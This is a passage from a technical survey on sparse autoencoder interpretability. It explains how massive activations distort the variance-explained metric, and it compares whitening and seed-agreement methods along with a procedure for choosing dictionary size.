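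### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have activation vectors a hundred or more times as long as the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found unusually large values in a few fixed entries of these vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in entries 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they appear only on the first token. These large values help create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention despite carrying little meaning.

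*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single such token can account for nearly all of the activation matrix's squared size. Let M be the squared length of the massive activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The massive activation's direction captures at least M, and the first singular direction captures at least as much as any other direction, so the first singular direction's share of the total is at least M/(M + R). If a text has 128 tokens, and the first token's activation has length 100 while the others have length 1, that share is at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%.

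Subtracting the average activation doesn't help. A signal with strength a on a fraction p of inputs, and zero on the rest, has a mean of pa and a mean square of pa². Its variance is therefore

pa² − (pa)² = p(1 − p)a²

With p = 1/128 and a = 100, this comes to 77.5, while the ordinary tokens contribute at most about 1.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In Pythia-160M, its share rises from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth, then falls to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stays around 4% or 5%.

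### A high score for a poor reconstruction

The error vector x − x̂ has one part along the first principal component and one part perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up. If w is the first component's share of the variance, then

FVU = w·FVU₁ + (1 − w)·FVU_rest

where FVU₁ is the unexplained share along the first component and FVU_rest is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries it causes less than 0.3% of the total error, which leaves

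FVU ≈ (1 − w)·FVU_rest

In GPT-2, the first component holds about 97% of the variance (w ≈ 0.97), and the SAE leaves 14% of the rest unexplained. The total FVU is therefore 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042, so the variance explained is 99.6%. The gap is larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves a third of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

| Model | Share of first component | Variance explained | Unexplained share of the rest |
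|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 22% |

Gemma's SAE has the lowest variance explained in this table, but it reconstructs the rest of the activation better than the SAEs for Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

A fixed variance threshold is a poor way to choose the number of concepts in these conditions. For GPT-2, one direction is enough to explain 95% of the variance. Using 65 directions explains about 98%, but the last 64 miss more than half of the variance that the first leaves unexplained.

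The effect of K also seems to vanish. The table adds variance explained to the earlier results for three dictionary sizes on GPT-2:

| Dictionary size K | Variance explained | Unexplained share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 99.20% | 17.6% |
| 3,072 | 99.32% | 14.9% |
| 6,144 | 99.41% | 13.1% |

Quadrupling K removes a quarter of the error, though someone reading only the middle column would probably keep the smallest dictionary. The proportional reduction is the same on either measure because the factor 1 − w is the same in every row. For one model, one layer and one set of texts, the ratio between two dictionaries' errors is therefore still informative, as long as both reconstruct the first component well. Fixed targets for variance explained are not informative, nor are comparisons of it between layers or models.

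Even splitting the text into pieces of a different length can change the variance explained. Delisle and Tan evaluated a publicly released dictionary for Pythia-160M on pieces of 128 and 2,049 tokens. It explained 97.6% of the variance in the short pieces and 88.1% in the long ones, although it missed a similar share of the variance outside the massive activations (19% and 18%). First tokens make up a larger share of the tokens in short pieces, which raises p and therefore the variance from the massive activations.

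Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling every activation vector to the same length, so that a massive activation counts no more than any other. For their GPT-2 dictionary, the error outside the first component is 1.03 times the total error on the scaled activations and 10.9 times on the original ones. For Gemma Scope the ratio is usually about 1.05, but it reaches 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, next to the layer that Engels and colleagues studied. Engels and colleagues' floor of 0.186 may therefore underestimate the error in the rest of the activation.

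Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, Delisle and Tan found that one component holds 96% of the variance in the activations for image patches. Their SAE explained 98.7% of the total variance but missed 34% of the variance outside that component. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 99.78% for a dictionary of 8,192 atoms and infers that the code preserves most of the information in the activations. If one component were as dominant in those activations as in DINOv2, the missing 0.22% would be about 6% of the variance outside it. That is still a good reconstruction, but the missing part could contain the details that distinguish one aircraft from another.

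### What the first component is good for

The weight that variance explained gives a dominant component would be justified if the component carried most of the information, so Delisle and Tan trained probes with and without it. The probes classified the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short messages, using the average activation over up to 64 tokens. Delisle and Tan averaged each model's accuracy over these four tasks, and the table gives the range of the averages across eight models.

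| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First component alone | 38–40% |
| Full activation | 79–86% |
| Full activation without the first component | 79–87% |

The two sentiment tasks have two classes each, the news task has four and the emotion task has six, so random guessing would average 35%. The emotion dataset is unbalanced, so always guessing one of its most common emotions would raise the average to roughly 39%. The first component is therefore barely better than a guess, and removing it changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Twenty atoms picked at random from the dictionary do better, at 46% to 49%.

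When the massive activations sit on the first token, their contribution to the average mostly reflects the text's length, because every text has a first token, whatever its topic.

The network's predictions still depend on the component. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value on every token with the overall average, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Replacing it with the average for each token position instead did not measurably increase Llama's loss, but still raised Qwen's to 4.44. In Llama, the component therefore acts much like a fixed value for each token position. One direction is enough to represent the component, so its size is not a reason to choose a larger K.

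### Rare and weak concepts

The formula p(1 − p)a² also gives the variance of a rare concept. Suppose a typical activation has length 10, so the total variance is 100, and a concept appears on one token in 10,000 with strength 20. Then p = 0.0001, and the concept's variance is 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 400 ≈ 0.04, or 0.04% of the total.

Suppose also that 20 common directions each have a variance of 4.95, for a total of 99, and that 25 concepts of this rare kind, each with its own perpendicular direction, add the remaining 1. Nineteen directions explain 94% of the variance and twenty explain 99%. Thresholds of 95% and 99% therefore both give r = 20, which discards all 25 rare concepts.

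On a token that contains one of these concepts, the concept accounts for about 400 of the activation's squared length of 499. The rank-20 SVD explains 99% of the variance overall but only about 20% of the squared length on that token. A probe can detect the concept perfectly from the full activation but not at all from the rank-20 reconstruction. Each of these concepts would appear 10,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens.

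A feature can explain little variance even if it isn't rare. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes the share of variance a feature explains from its computational role, meaning what it contributes to the output once the network has computed it. In an example from *Representation biases* (2025), a network computes two features, one easy and one hard, and uses both in the same way to produce yes-or-no outputs. The easy feature explains more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. An analyst who keeps 95% of the variance could lose the hard feature, one of the two that the network computes.

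SAEs have a similar bias because their loss averages the squared error over all inputs. In the worked case, giving a rare concept its own atom lowers the average error by only 0.04 out of 100. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a likely instance from a dataset of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. According to the paper, this happened because the SAE had too few examples to learn a dedicated atom.

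More relevant training data can help SAEs learn rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs, which are trained on text that a search system selects as relevant to a narrow subject. If the selection raises a concept's frequency from one token in 10,000 to one in 100, the concept's variance rises about a hundredfold with no change in K.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method's other component, a tilted loss that emphasises the inputs with the highest error. In its standard form, for N inputs with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

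(1/t)·ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. For nine inputs with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 5, the average is 1.4, while the tilted loss with t = 1 is 2.85. The difficult input gets 86% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 10% under the average. But the tilt adds weight to inputs with high error whether or not a rare concept is the cause, so a massive activation with a poor reconstruction would dominate the training even more than it does under the average.

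### Whitening

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. It projects each centred activation onto the singular directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

y_i = q_i·(x − x̄) / √(λ_i + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. The dictionary works with y, and the inverse transformation returns its reconstruction to the original scale.

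Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 atoms at several levels of sparsity, each with and without whitening, and evaluated them with SAEBench. The table shows averages over both models and both dictionary sizes. A loss score of 1 means inserting the reconstruction doesn't harm the model's predictions.

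| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-atom probe accuracy | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

All of these changes are statistically significant. Someone choosing by variance explained or by the loss score would have rejected the dictionaries whose atoms matched the labels better. The gain of about 5.5 points also looks large next to the small differences Karvonen and colleagues found between dictionary sizes on the same kind of probe.

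The reason for the gain is less clear. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening treats all directions as equally important, and that reconstruction gets worse because the dictionary uses capacity on directions that are mostly noise. But they also describe undoing the whitening before computing the training error, in which case high-variance directions still count for more. Whitening would then act mainly through the encoder's inputs and, in the ReLU dictionaries, through the sparsity penalty. TopK has no such penalty and improved just as much, so the change in the inputs probably matters more.

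In the worked example, whitening raises a rare concept's variance from 0.04 to 1, equal to that of a common direction, but it would do the same for a direction containing only noise. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that in the embeddings of several pretrained encoders, whitening moved most of the squared length out of the directions related to meaning and into directions that previously had almost no variance.

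Whitening also makes the SVD useless for choosing K. Once every direction has variance 1, the lowest possible FVU is 1 − K/d, whatever the data. A 90% threshold then always selects 90% of the dimensions, which is 692 for GPT-2.

### Comparing the corrections

Dropping the first token is the simplest correction, but it works only if all the massive activations are at that token. It lowers the first component's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen the share barely changes and is still 99.7%. In Gemma-2-2B it falls only from 77% to 67%, and reaches 15% when Delisle and Tan also exclude the tokenizer's special tokens. The result can also depend on the tokenizer's settings. Without the special token that normally opens a text, Llama's share is still 91% after dropping the first position. Checking whether the correction worked takes one more SVD to recompute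 the share.

Removing the component itself works wherever the tokens occur. One can subtract it before training, train the dictionary on the remainder, and add it back afterwards. Delisle and Tan compared this with whitening and with excluding activations with very large norms from the training data. Each method below uses 64 coefficients per token, including the first component's coefficient if the method stores it separately.

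| Method | GPT-2, FVU_rest | GPT-2, model's loss | Qwen, FVU_rest | Qwen, model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| First component stored separately | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Long activations left out of training | 76.9 | 5.320 | 253 | 2.866 |

The last row shows how a dictionary trained without massive activations performs on them. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's filtered dictionary is as good as the others. Filtering is therefore reasonable only if nobody will use the dictionary on the excluded tokens.

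Storing the component separately is the better default, since it does about as well as whitening on the rest of the activation and keeps the relative sizes of the other directions. It helps little in GPT-2. Choosing K often doesn't require retraining, because one can compute FVU_rest for existing dictionaries. With 20 atoms per probe, the correction changed average probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

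The whitening in this comparison is only partial. Delisle and Tan set ε to 10⁻⁴ times the largest variance. In Qwen, this ε is far above the average variance of the other directions, so the formula shrinks the first component but multiplies most of the others by nearly the same factor. The first component's share of the variance falls from 99.9% to roughly a tenth, and the remaining directions keep much of their original order. This probably explains why the result is so close to storing the first component separately.

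Another option is to insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much its prediction loss increases, which weights directions by their effect on the output. In Qwen, whitening lowers both the model's loss and FVU_rest, but variance explained does not show this improvement because the total FVU more than doubles, from 0.0004 to 0.00096.

Average loss can also hide a missing concept. If omitting a concept raises the loss by 1 nat on each token where it appears, and it appears on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 nats, which is less than the differences between methods in the table. The whitening results from Sarawatula and Klindt show that a dictionary can damage the model's predictions slightly more than another and still have atoms that match labels better. Loss after substitution is the right test for a dictionary that has to replace the activations,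 but testing whether a dictionary has found a particular concept requires a set of examples that contain it.

### When the variance curve remains sound

The SVD bound on squared error holds for every K below d (above d it gives no guidance), with or without massive activations. What changes is the meaning of a target such as 10%. To set a target for the variance outside the first component, one can use the same bound without λ₁:

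FVU_rest ≥ (λ_{K+2} + … + λ_d) / (λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where K counts the atoms in addition to the first component. In the earlier eight-dimensional example, with variances 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, five directions bring the total FVU down to 10% but leave 20% of the variance outside the first component. Getting below 10% there takes six further directions, or seven in all.

The curve is also a fair guide to concepts that are common and strong. Suppose an analyst keeps enough directions to leave a fraction δ of the total variance V, and a concept is uncorrelated with the rest of the activation. The concept's contribution to the discarded variance can't exceed δV, so the share of its squared strength that the SVD discards is at most

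δV / (p(1 − p)a²)

With V = 100 and a 99% threshold, δV is 1. A concept that appears on 10% of inputs with strength 10 has a variance of 9, so the SVD discards at most 11% of the concept. For the concept with p = 0.0001 and a = 20, the formula gives an upper bound of 25, or 2,500%, so the SVD could discard all of it. A 99% threshold is guaranteed to keep some of this concept only if its strength exceeds 100, ten times the length of a typical activation.

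## Recovery and repeatability as the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary usually contains atoms that a smaller one lacks. These extra atoms may correspond to something in the network, or they may depend on the random seed used in training. On artificial data with known atoms, researchers can check whether training finds them. On real activations, they can retrain the dictionary with a different seed and check whether the same atoms come back.

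### Matching two dictionaries

Atoms have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing them up. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two atoms. If π(j) is the partner of atom j in the other dictionary, the agreement is the average cosine over all pairs:

agreement = (1/K)·[cos(v₁, v′_π(1)) + … + cos(v_K, v′_π(K))]

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average without trying every possibility. When the other dictionary contains the true atoms, the same formula measures recovery.

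Pairing each atom with its nearest neighbour takes less compute, but two atoms can then have the same partner. The choice of method rarely matters, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found nearly identical sets of matched atoms when they tried both.

Unrelated dictionaries score above zero because each atom is matched to the best of many candidates. For random atoms in 768 dimensions, the earlier formula √(2 ln K / d) gives a best cosine of about 0.14 with 3,072 candidates and 0.16 with 12,288. Researchers commonly call an atom shared if its cosine is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. An average is harder to interpret, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms match perfectly and the rest are unrelated, or that every atom is 60° from its partner.

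If there is one true dictionary, two runs that both find it must agree, so if they disagree, at least one has not fully found it. But runs can also agree without finding it. PCA returns the same directions on every run if their variances differ, whether or not those directions match any concept. Hedging and absorption can also recur with every seed, because they lower the training loss.

Agreement between dictionaries doesn't reveal needless splitting either. If two dictionaries each cover a circle with n evenly spaced atoms, every atom is within 180/n degrees of an atom in the other dictionary. With four or more atoms, the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest match is above 0.7, so all of them count as shared even if dozens of them represent a single feature.

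### Recovery of known atoms

*Beyond SAEs* tests recovery with artificial 768-dimensional activations. Each activation is a positively weighted sum of about 60 atoms from a true dictionary of 3,072 to 12,288 random directions. The trained dictionary always has as many atoms as the true one, so a wrong K can't explain a failure. Each method trains on a million activations for five epochs, with three seeds.

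The table shows the results when all atoms are equally common. ConSDL, a method explained below, searches for the best code for each input.

| Number of atoms | TopK recovery | TopK agreement between seeds | TopK variance explained | ConSDL recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 82% | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 65% | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 41% | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 40% | 0.98 |

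TopK recovery collapses between 6,144 and 9,216 atoms. At 12,288 it is barely above the level expected from random directions, although the dictionary still explains 40% of the variance. The dictionary has no dead atoms or near-duplicates, so the usual checks for wasted atoms would not detect the problem. Each true atom appears about 4,900 times in the training data, so a lack of examples is an unlikely cause.

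According to *Beyond SAEs*, earlier studies on artificial data disagreed, with Song and colleagues (2025) reporting successful recovery and Pacela and colleagues (2026) reporting failure. The sharp drop in the table suggests that both could be right for the settings they used. Song and colleagues also found that agreement between seeds varies substantially with the configuration, so agreement measured at one K and s may not hold at another.

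### Common and rare atoms

Real concepts aren't equally common, so the researchers made the frequency of the r-th most common atom proportional to r^(−β). A larger β gives a longer tail of rare atoms. The table shows TopK recovery.

| Number of atoms | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
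| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The conclusion in *Beyond SAEs* that recovery declines as the tail gets longer holds for the two smaller dictionaries, but in the larger ones a long tail helps TopK. This is probably because a long tail makes the problem effectively smaller. With 12,288 atoms and β = 1, the 3,072 most common atoms account for about 85% of all occurrences, compared with 25% when all are equally common. TopK can then learn many of the common atoms even if it misses the rare ones. ReLU dictionaries benefit less. With 12,288 atoms, their recovery rises from 0.37 at β = 0 to 0.44 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.17 at β = 1.

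The average recovery at a given K therefore depends heavily on how common the concepts are, which nobody knows for a real network. The artificial atoms also occur independently of one another, whereas real concepts often don't.

### The single-pass encoder

An encoder that computes its code in one pass makes more mistakes as the number of atoms grows, even if it uses the true atoms. Suppose it takes the inner product of each atom with the activation. For an absent atom, the result is around 0, give or take 0.3 because of overlap with the atoms that are present. For a present atom, the result is around 1, with the same variation from overlap and some more because the atom's own strength varies. With 3,072 atoms, roughly 15 of the 60 largest values belong to absent atoms. With 12,288, four times as many absent atoms could produce a large value by chance, and the number of mistakes rises to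 roughly 21.

A trained encoder can do somewhat better than plain inner products, but it still made avoidable errors in these experiments. For TopK with 3,072 atoms, searching for better codes while keeping the trained atoms fixed raised the correlation between the learned and true weights from 0.86 to 0.95, and the variance explained from 81% to 92%. With 12,288 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

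Better codes can improve a dictionary during training, because the code determines which atoms change on each input, and an atom that is active by mistake moves towards concepts it shouldn't represent. After training, better codes can't correct atoms that are wrong.

### Searching for the code during training

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the method that *Beyond SAEs* proposes, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the non-negative code z that minimises

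½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_K)

The search takes 30 steps. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then lowers them slightly and sets any negative ones to zero.

This makes the selection of each atom depend on which parts of the input other atoms already account for. In the example at the start, selecting atoms by inner product wrongly picked v₂ alongside v₄. Subtracting 5v₄ from the input leaves a remainder of (0.4, −0.3, 1). The remainder's inner product with v₂ is negative, and its largest is with v₃, the atom still missing from the code.

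ConSDL then recalculates the weights of the selected atoms without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. When it updates the dictionary, it also penalises atoms that are active on the same input and point in very similar directions. It recovers the true atoms with an average cosine of at least 0.92 in all 16 combinations of size and frequency.

The artificial data suit ConSDL particularly well because every activation is a sparse sum with positive weights. The search also takes a lot of compute, since 30 steps require roughly as much as 30 passes through an ordinary SAE.

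Searching for codes isn't sufficient on real activations either. In a test on Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms, the search alone left 9,767 atoms dead, and agreement between seeds was 0.29. Recalculating the weights raised agreement to 0.84 but left 3,191 near-duplicates. The full method, which includes a similarity penalty, removed the near-duplicates and reached an agreement of 0.81. Near-duplicates raise the agreement score because a direction with several copies counts several times. Removing them from the dictionary without the penalty lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.79.

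### High agreement on the wrong atoms

Across the artificial experiments, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery. This supports using agreement where the ground truth is unknown, but there are serious exceptions. With 12,288 atoms and β = 1, two runs of MP-SAE, which selects its atoms one at a time, had an agreement of 0.60 but a recovery of only 0.19, close to chance.

The problem was visible in the codes. The weights of matched atoms in the two runs had a correlation of 0.05, so atoms with similar directions were active on different inputs. Across all the artificial experiments, agreement between codes was also a better guide to how well the true codes were recovered, with a correlation of 0.99. A comparison of seeds should therefore include the codes as well as the atoms' directions.

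### How many atoms recur in language models

The true concepts behind real activations are unknown, so studies can measure only how well separately trained dictionaries agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They counted an atom as shared if its direction and its encoder row both matched those of the same atom in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

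By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two of about 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia, the shared fraction fell as K or s increased and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their atoms than TopK dictionaries did.

Part of the fall with K may reflect incomplete training, since larger dictionaries need more tokens.

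A larger dictionary can also look less reliable because a smaller percentage of its atoms recur, even though the number that recur is higher. For example, if 80% of atoms recur in a dictionary of 4,000 and 60% recur in one of 8,000, the number of repeatable atoms rises from 3,200 to 4,800.

Training more dictionaries slowly reduces the share of unmatched atoms. With nine seeds, about 35% of the atoms in a Pythia dictionary still appeared in no other run. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the trend much better than one that falls to zero.

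Some of the unmatched atoms have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner was only 0.10.

### Subspaces that recur when atoms don't

To measure the repeatability of individual atoms, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 with K = 16,384 and s = 64, then counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match for each atom. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of them. Most atoms recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

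The atoms that rarely recurred were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that nearly always recurred. The unstable atoms also responded more often to surface details. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them and 11% of the stable atoms.

Removing unstable atoms did little harm. Because these atoms are rarely active, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable atoms. This still affected variance explained and the language model's predictions much less than removing the stable atoms did. Unstable atoms therefore matter less on average, though a few could still be important.

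The unstable atoms also don't seem to be random directions, because the main singular directions of those in one dictionary capture much of the variation among those in another. Different runs may therefore divide the same subspace in different ways.

For example, suppose one run learns the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same three dimensions. But no atom in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any atom in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the sets share no atoms. If each input contained only one of the first three directions, sparse training should lead to the first set. The choice is arbitrary when no set gives sparser codes than the others.

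This explanation has limits because the region that two runs would have in common is still large. The unstable atoms have an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the activation dimension, or about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions for GPT-2, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. A different cause affects about 1% of atoms in the models that Delisle and Tan studied. These atoms partly align with a dominant first component and almost never recur.

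A large K doesn't have to produce unstable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of 16,384 atoms from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary of the same size. But some of its atoms became less repeatable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction.

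### Keeping atoms close to the data

Another way to make atoms more repeatable is to restrict where they can point. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found agreement of only about 0.5 between TopK dictionaries for the vision model DINOv2. They propose making every atom a weighted average of activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the atoms within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations.

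They report that this makes SAEs about as repeatable as older dictionary methods without increasing reconstruction error. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the hull.

The restriction can also exclude the correct atoms. Suppose each input contains exactly two of three perpendicular features at strength 1, so the possible activations are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The average of these closest in direction to the first feature is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.82 with it. Every run could find this atom even though it mixes all three features. The relaxed version reduces the problem only if it lets atoms move far enough from such averages.

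Independent evidence is limited. *Beyond SAEs* leaves Archetypal SAEs out of its comparison because the researchers couldn't get stable results from these models in their own settings.

### Three dictionary sizes on real activations

*Beyond SAEs* compares dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 atoms on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with three seeds for each combination. All four networks have 768-dimensional activations, so the dictionary sizes are 4, 8 and 16 times the activation dimension. The table shows agreement at s ≈ 64 for three of the networks.

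| Network | Method | K = 3,072 | K = 6,144 | K = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | TopK | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | ConSDL | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2 | ConSDL | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 | ConSDL | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Agreement falls as K grows everywhere in the table, but the amount depends on the network and the method. When K quadruples, TopK's agreement falls by 0.29 on DINOv2 but only 0.04 on GPT-2. ConSDL's agreement falls by 0.10 on DINOv2, so much of TopK's drop there comes from the training method rather than a shortage of repeatable directions.

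Agreement also depends on the active count, s. With 3,072 atoms, TopK agreement on DINOv2 is highest at s = 32, but with 12,288 atoms it is higher at s = 64 (0.60) than at s = 32 (0.50). A sweep at s = 32 alone would exaggerate the effect of K.

Dead atoms can have a larger effect than either. For a ReLU dictionary for GPT-2 with 12,288 atoms, agreement is 0.42 at s ≈ 32, where 7,243 atoms are dead, and 0.84 at s ≈ 128, where about 119 are dead. Dead atoms mostly keep the directions they had when they stopped activating, so comparisons between seeds should exclude them.

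With ConSDL, the extra atoms often represent finer details that recur across seeds. On CLIP, an atom for golden retrievers in the smallest dictionary corresponds to six atoms in the largest, which represent features such as fur, tails and puppies. Across the four networks, 45% to 55% of the repeatable atoms in the smallest dictionary have at least two repeatable counterparts in the largest.

Greater agreement doesn't necessarily make atoms more useful. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, single-atom probes at the largest dictionary size had nearly the same AUC with ConSDL as with TopK (0.73 vs. 0.72 on Pythia, and 0.74 vs. 0.75 on GPT-2).

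### Agreement as a limit on K

One way to choose K is to increase it until the added atoms stop recurring. This rule should use the number of recurring atoms, not the percentage, and the resulting limit may still depend more on the training method than on the network. On DINOv2, for example, requiring an agreement of at least 0.75 would stop TopK at 6,144 atoms but allow ConSDL to reach at least 12,288.

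The rule can also reject real concepts. Suppose a network represents 10,000 equally rare concepts, and a dictionary has room for 2,000 of them after covering the common ones. If each run learns 2,000 at random, only 20% of one run's rare atoms will appear in another, even though every atom matches a real concept. With room for 8,000, 80% would. A larger K would then improve agreement on rare concepts, but a researcher who stopped at the first low score would not see the improvement.

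At almost any K, some concepts will get their own atom in some runs but not in others. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a concept whose frequency is about one divided by the number of working atoms would get its own atom in only about half of runs, if the chance is independent between seeds. A rare atom's failure to recur is therefore weak evidence against it, especially if the dictionary had few examples to learn it from.

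A clear description isn't enough reason to trust such an atom. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce atoms with plausible descriptions. A better test is whether the atom detects new examples of the described concept and whether changing it has the expected effect on the network.

Seed agreement is more useful for detecting failed training and choosing which atoms to check further than for setting a maximum K. If agreement drops sharply, the first things to change are the active count, the number of training tokens and the training method. If the number of recurring atoms still doesn't grow after these changes, a larger dictionary is hard to justify for finding common concepts, but it may still be worthwhile for finding a particular rare one.

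## A procedure for choosing the number of concepts

Error, sparsity, probes and repeatability often lead to different choices of dictionary size, so a researcher has to decide which of them matters before comparing sizes. After making that decision, the researcher does a small grid of training runs and then chooses K.

1. Name the intended use, and write down which measure will decide.
2. Inspect the leading singular directions and treat any that dominate the variance.
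3. If the dictionary will have fewer atoms than dimensions, use the SVD curve to find the minimum K.
4. Train dictionaries over a grid of K and s, with several seeds.
5. For each dictionary, record held-out error, the model's loss after substitution, atoms in use, seed agreement and sparse-probe accuracy.
6. Choose the smallest K beyond which the gains fall within seed noise.
7. Confirm the choice on data and labels that played no part in it.

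### Before training

The procedure starts with the dictionary's intended use because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a measure that favours a preferred K. The written note should also state the smallest gain worth having, such as one percentage point of probe accuracy, because step 6 can't always be decided from seed noise alone.

A dominant direction can hide the effect of K, as it did in GPT-2, so the researcher should store it separately or leave it out when computing the error. The researcher has to do this before step 3, or the SVD curve will look almost complete after one atom.

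The SVD curve then reduces the number of training runs by showing where the grid of dictionary sizes can start. If the curve reaches the target FVU at 120 directions, for example, the grid can start at 120 atoms. The curve doesn't show where the grid should end, and the rules for choosing a rank don't give the number of concepts. This step doesn't apply to dictionaries larger than the activation dimension.

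### The grid

Each size in the grid should be at least double the previous one, because error changes so slowly with K that differences between closely spaced sizes would be mostly noise. The grid also has to vary s, since the best s can change with K.

Small dictionaries add little to the total computation. If the number of training tokens has to grow as K^0.65, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the total computation grows as K^1.65. In a grid of four sizes, each double the last, the largest then takes about 69% of the computation. One way to save computation is to train every combination once and add seeds only for the sizes still in contention. Training every size on the same number of tokens also saves computation, but it puts the largest dictionaries at a disadvantage.

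Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. Pooling the variation from four dictionary sizes with three seeds each narrows this to between 0.7 and 1.9 times, provided the noise is similar at every size.

### Why five measures

Held-out error is precise, but it can be lower when atoms mix or split concepts. Counting the atoms in use gives the dictionary's effective size, which can be smaller than the nominal K. Seed agreement shows how many of those atoms another training run would find. Sparse probes compare atoms with human labels, so they cover only labelled concepts.

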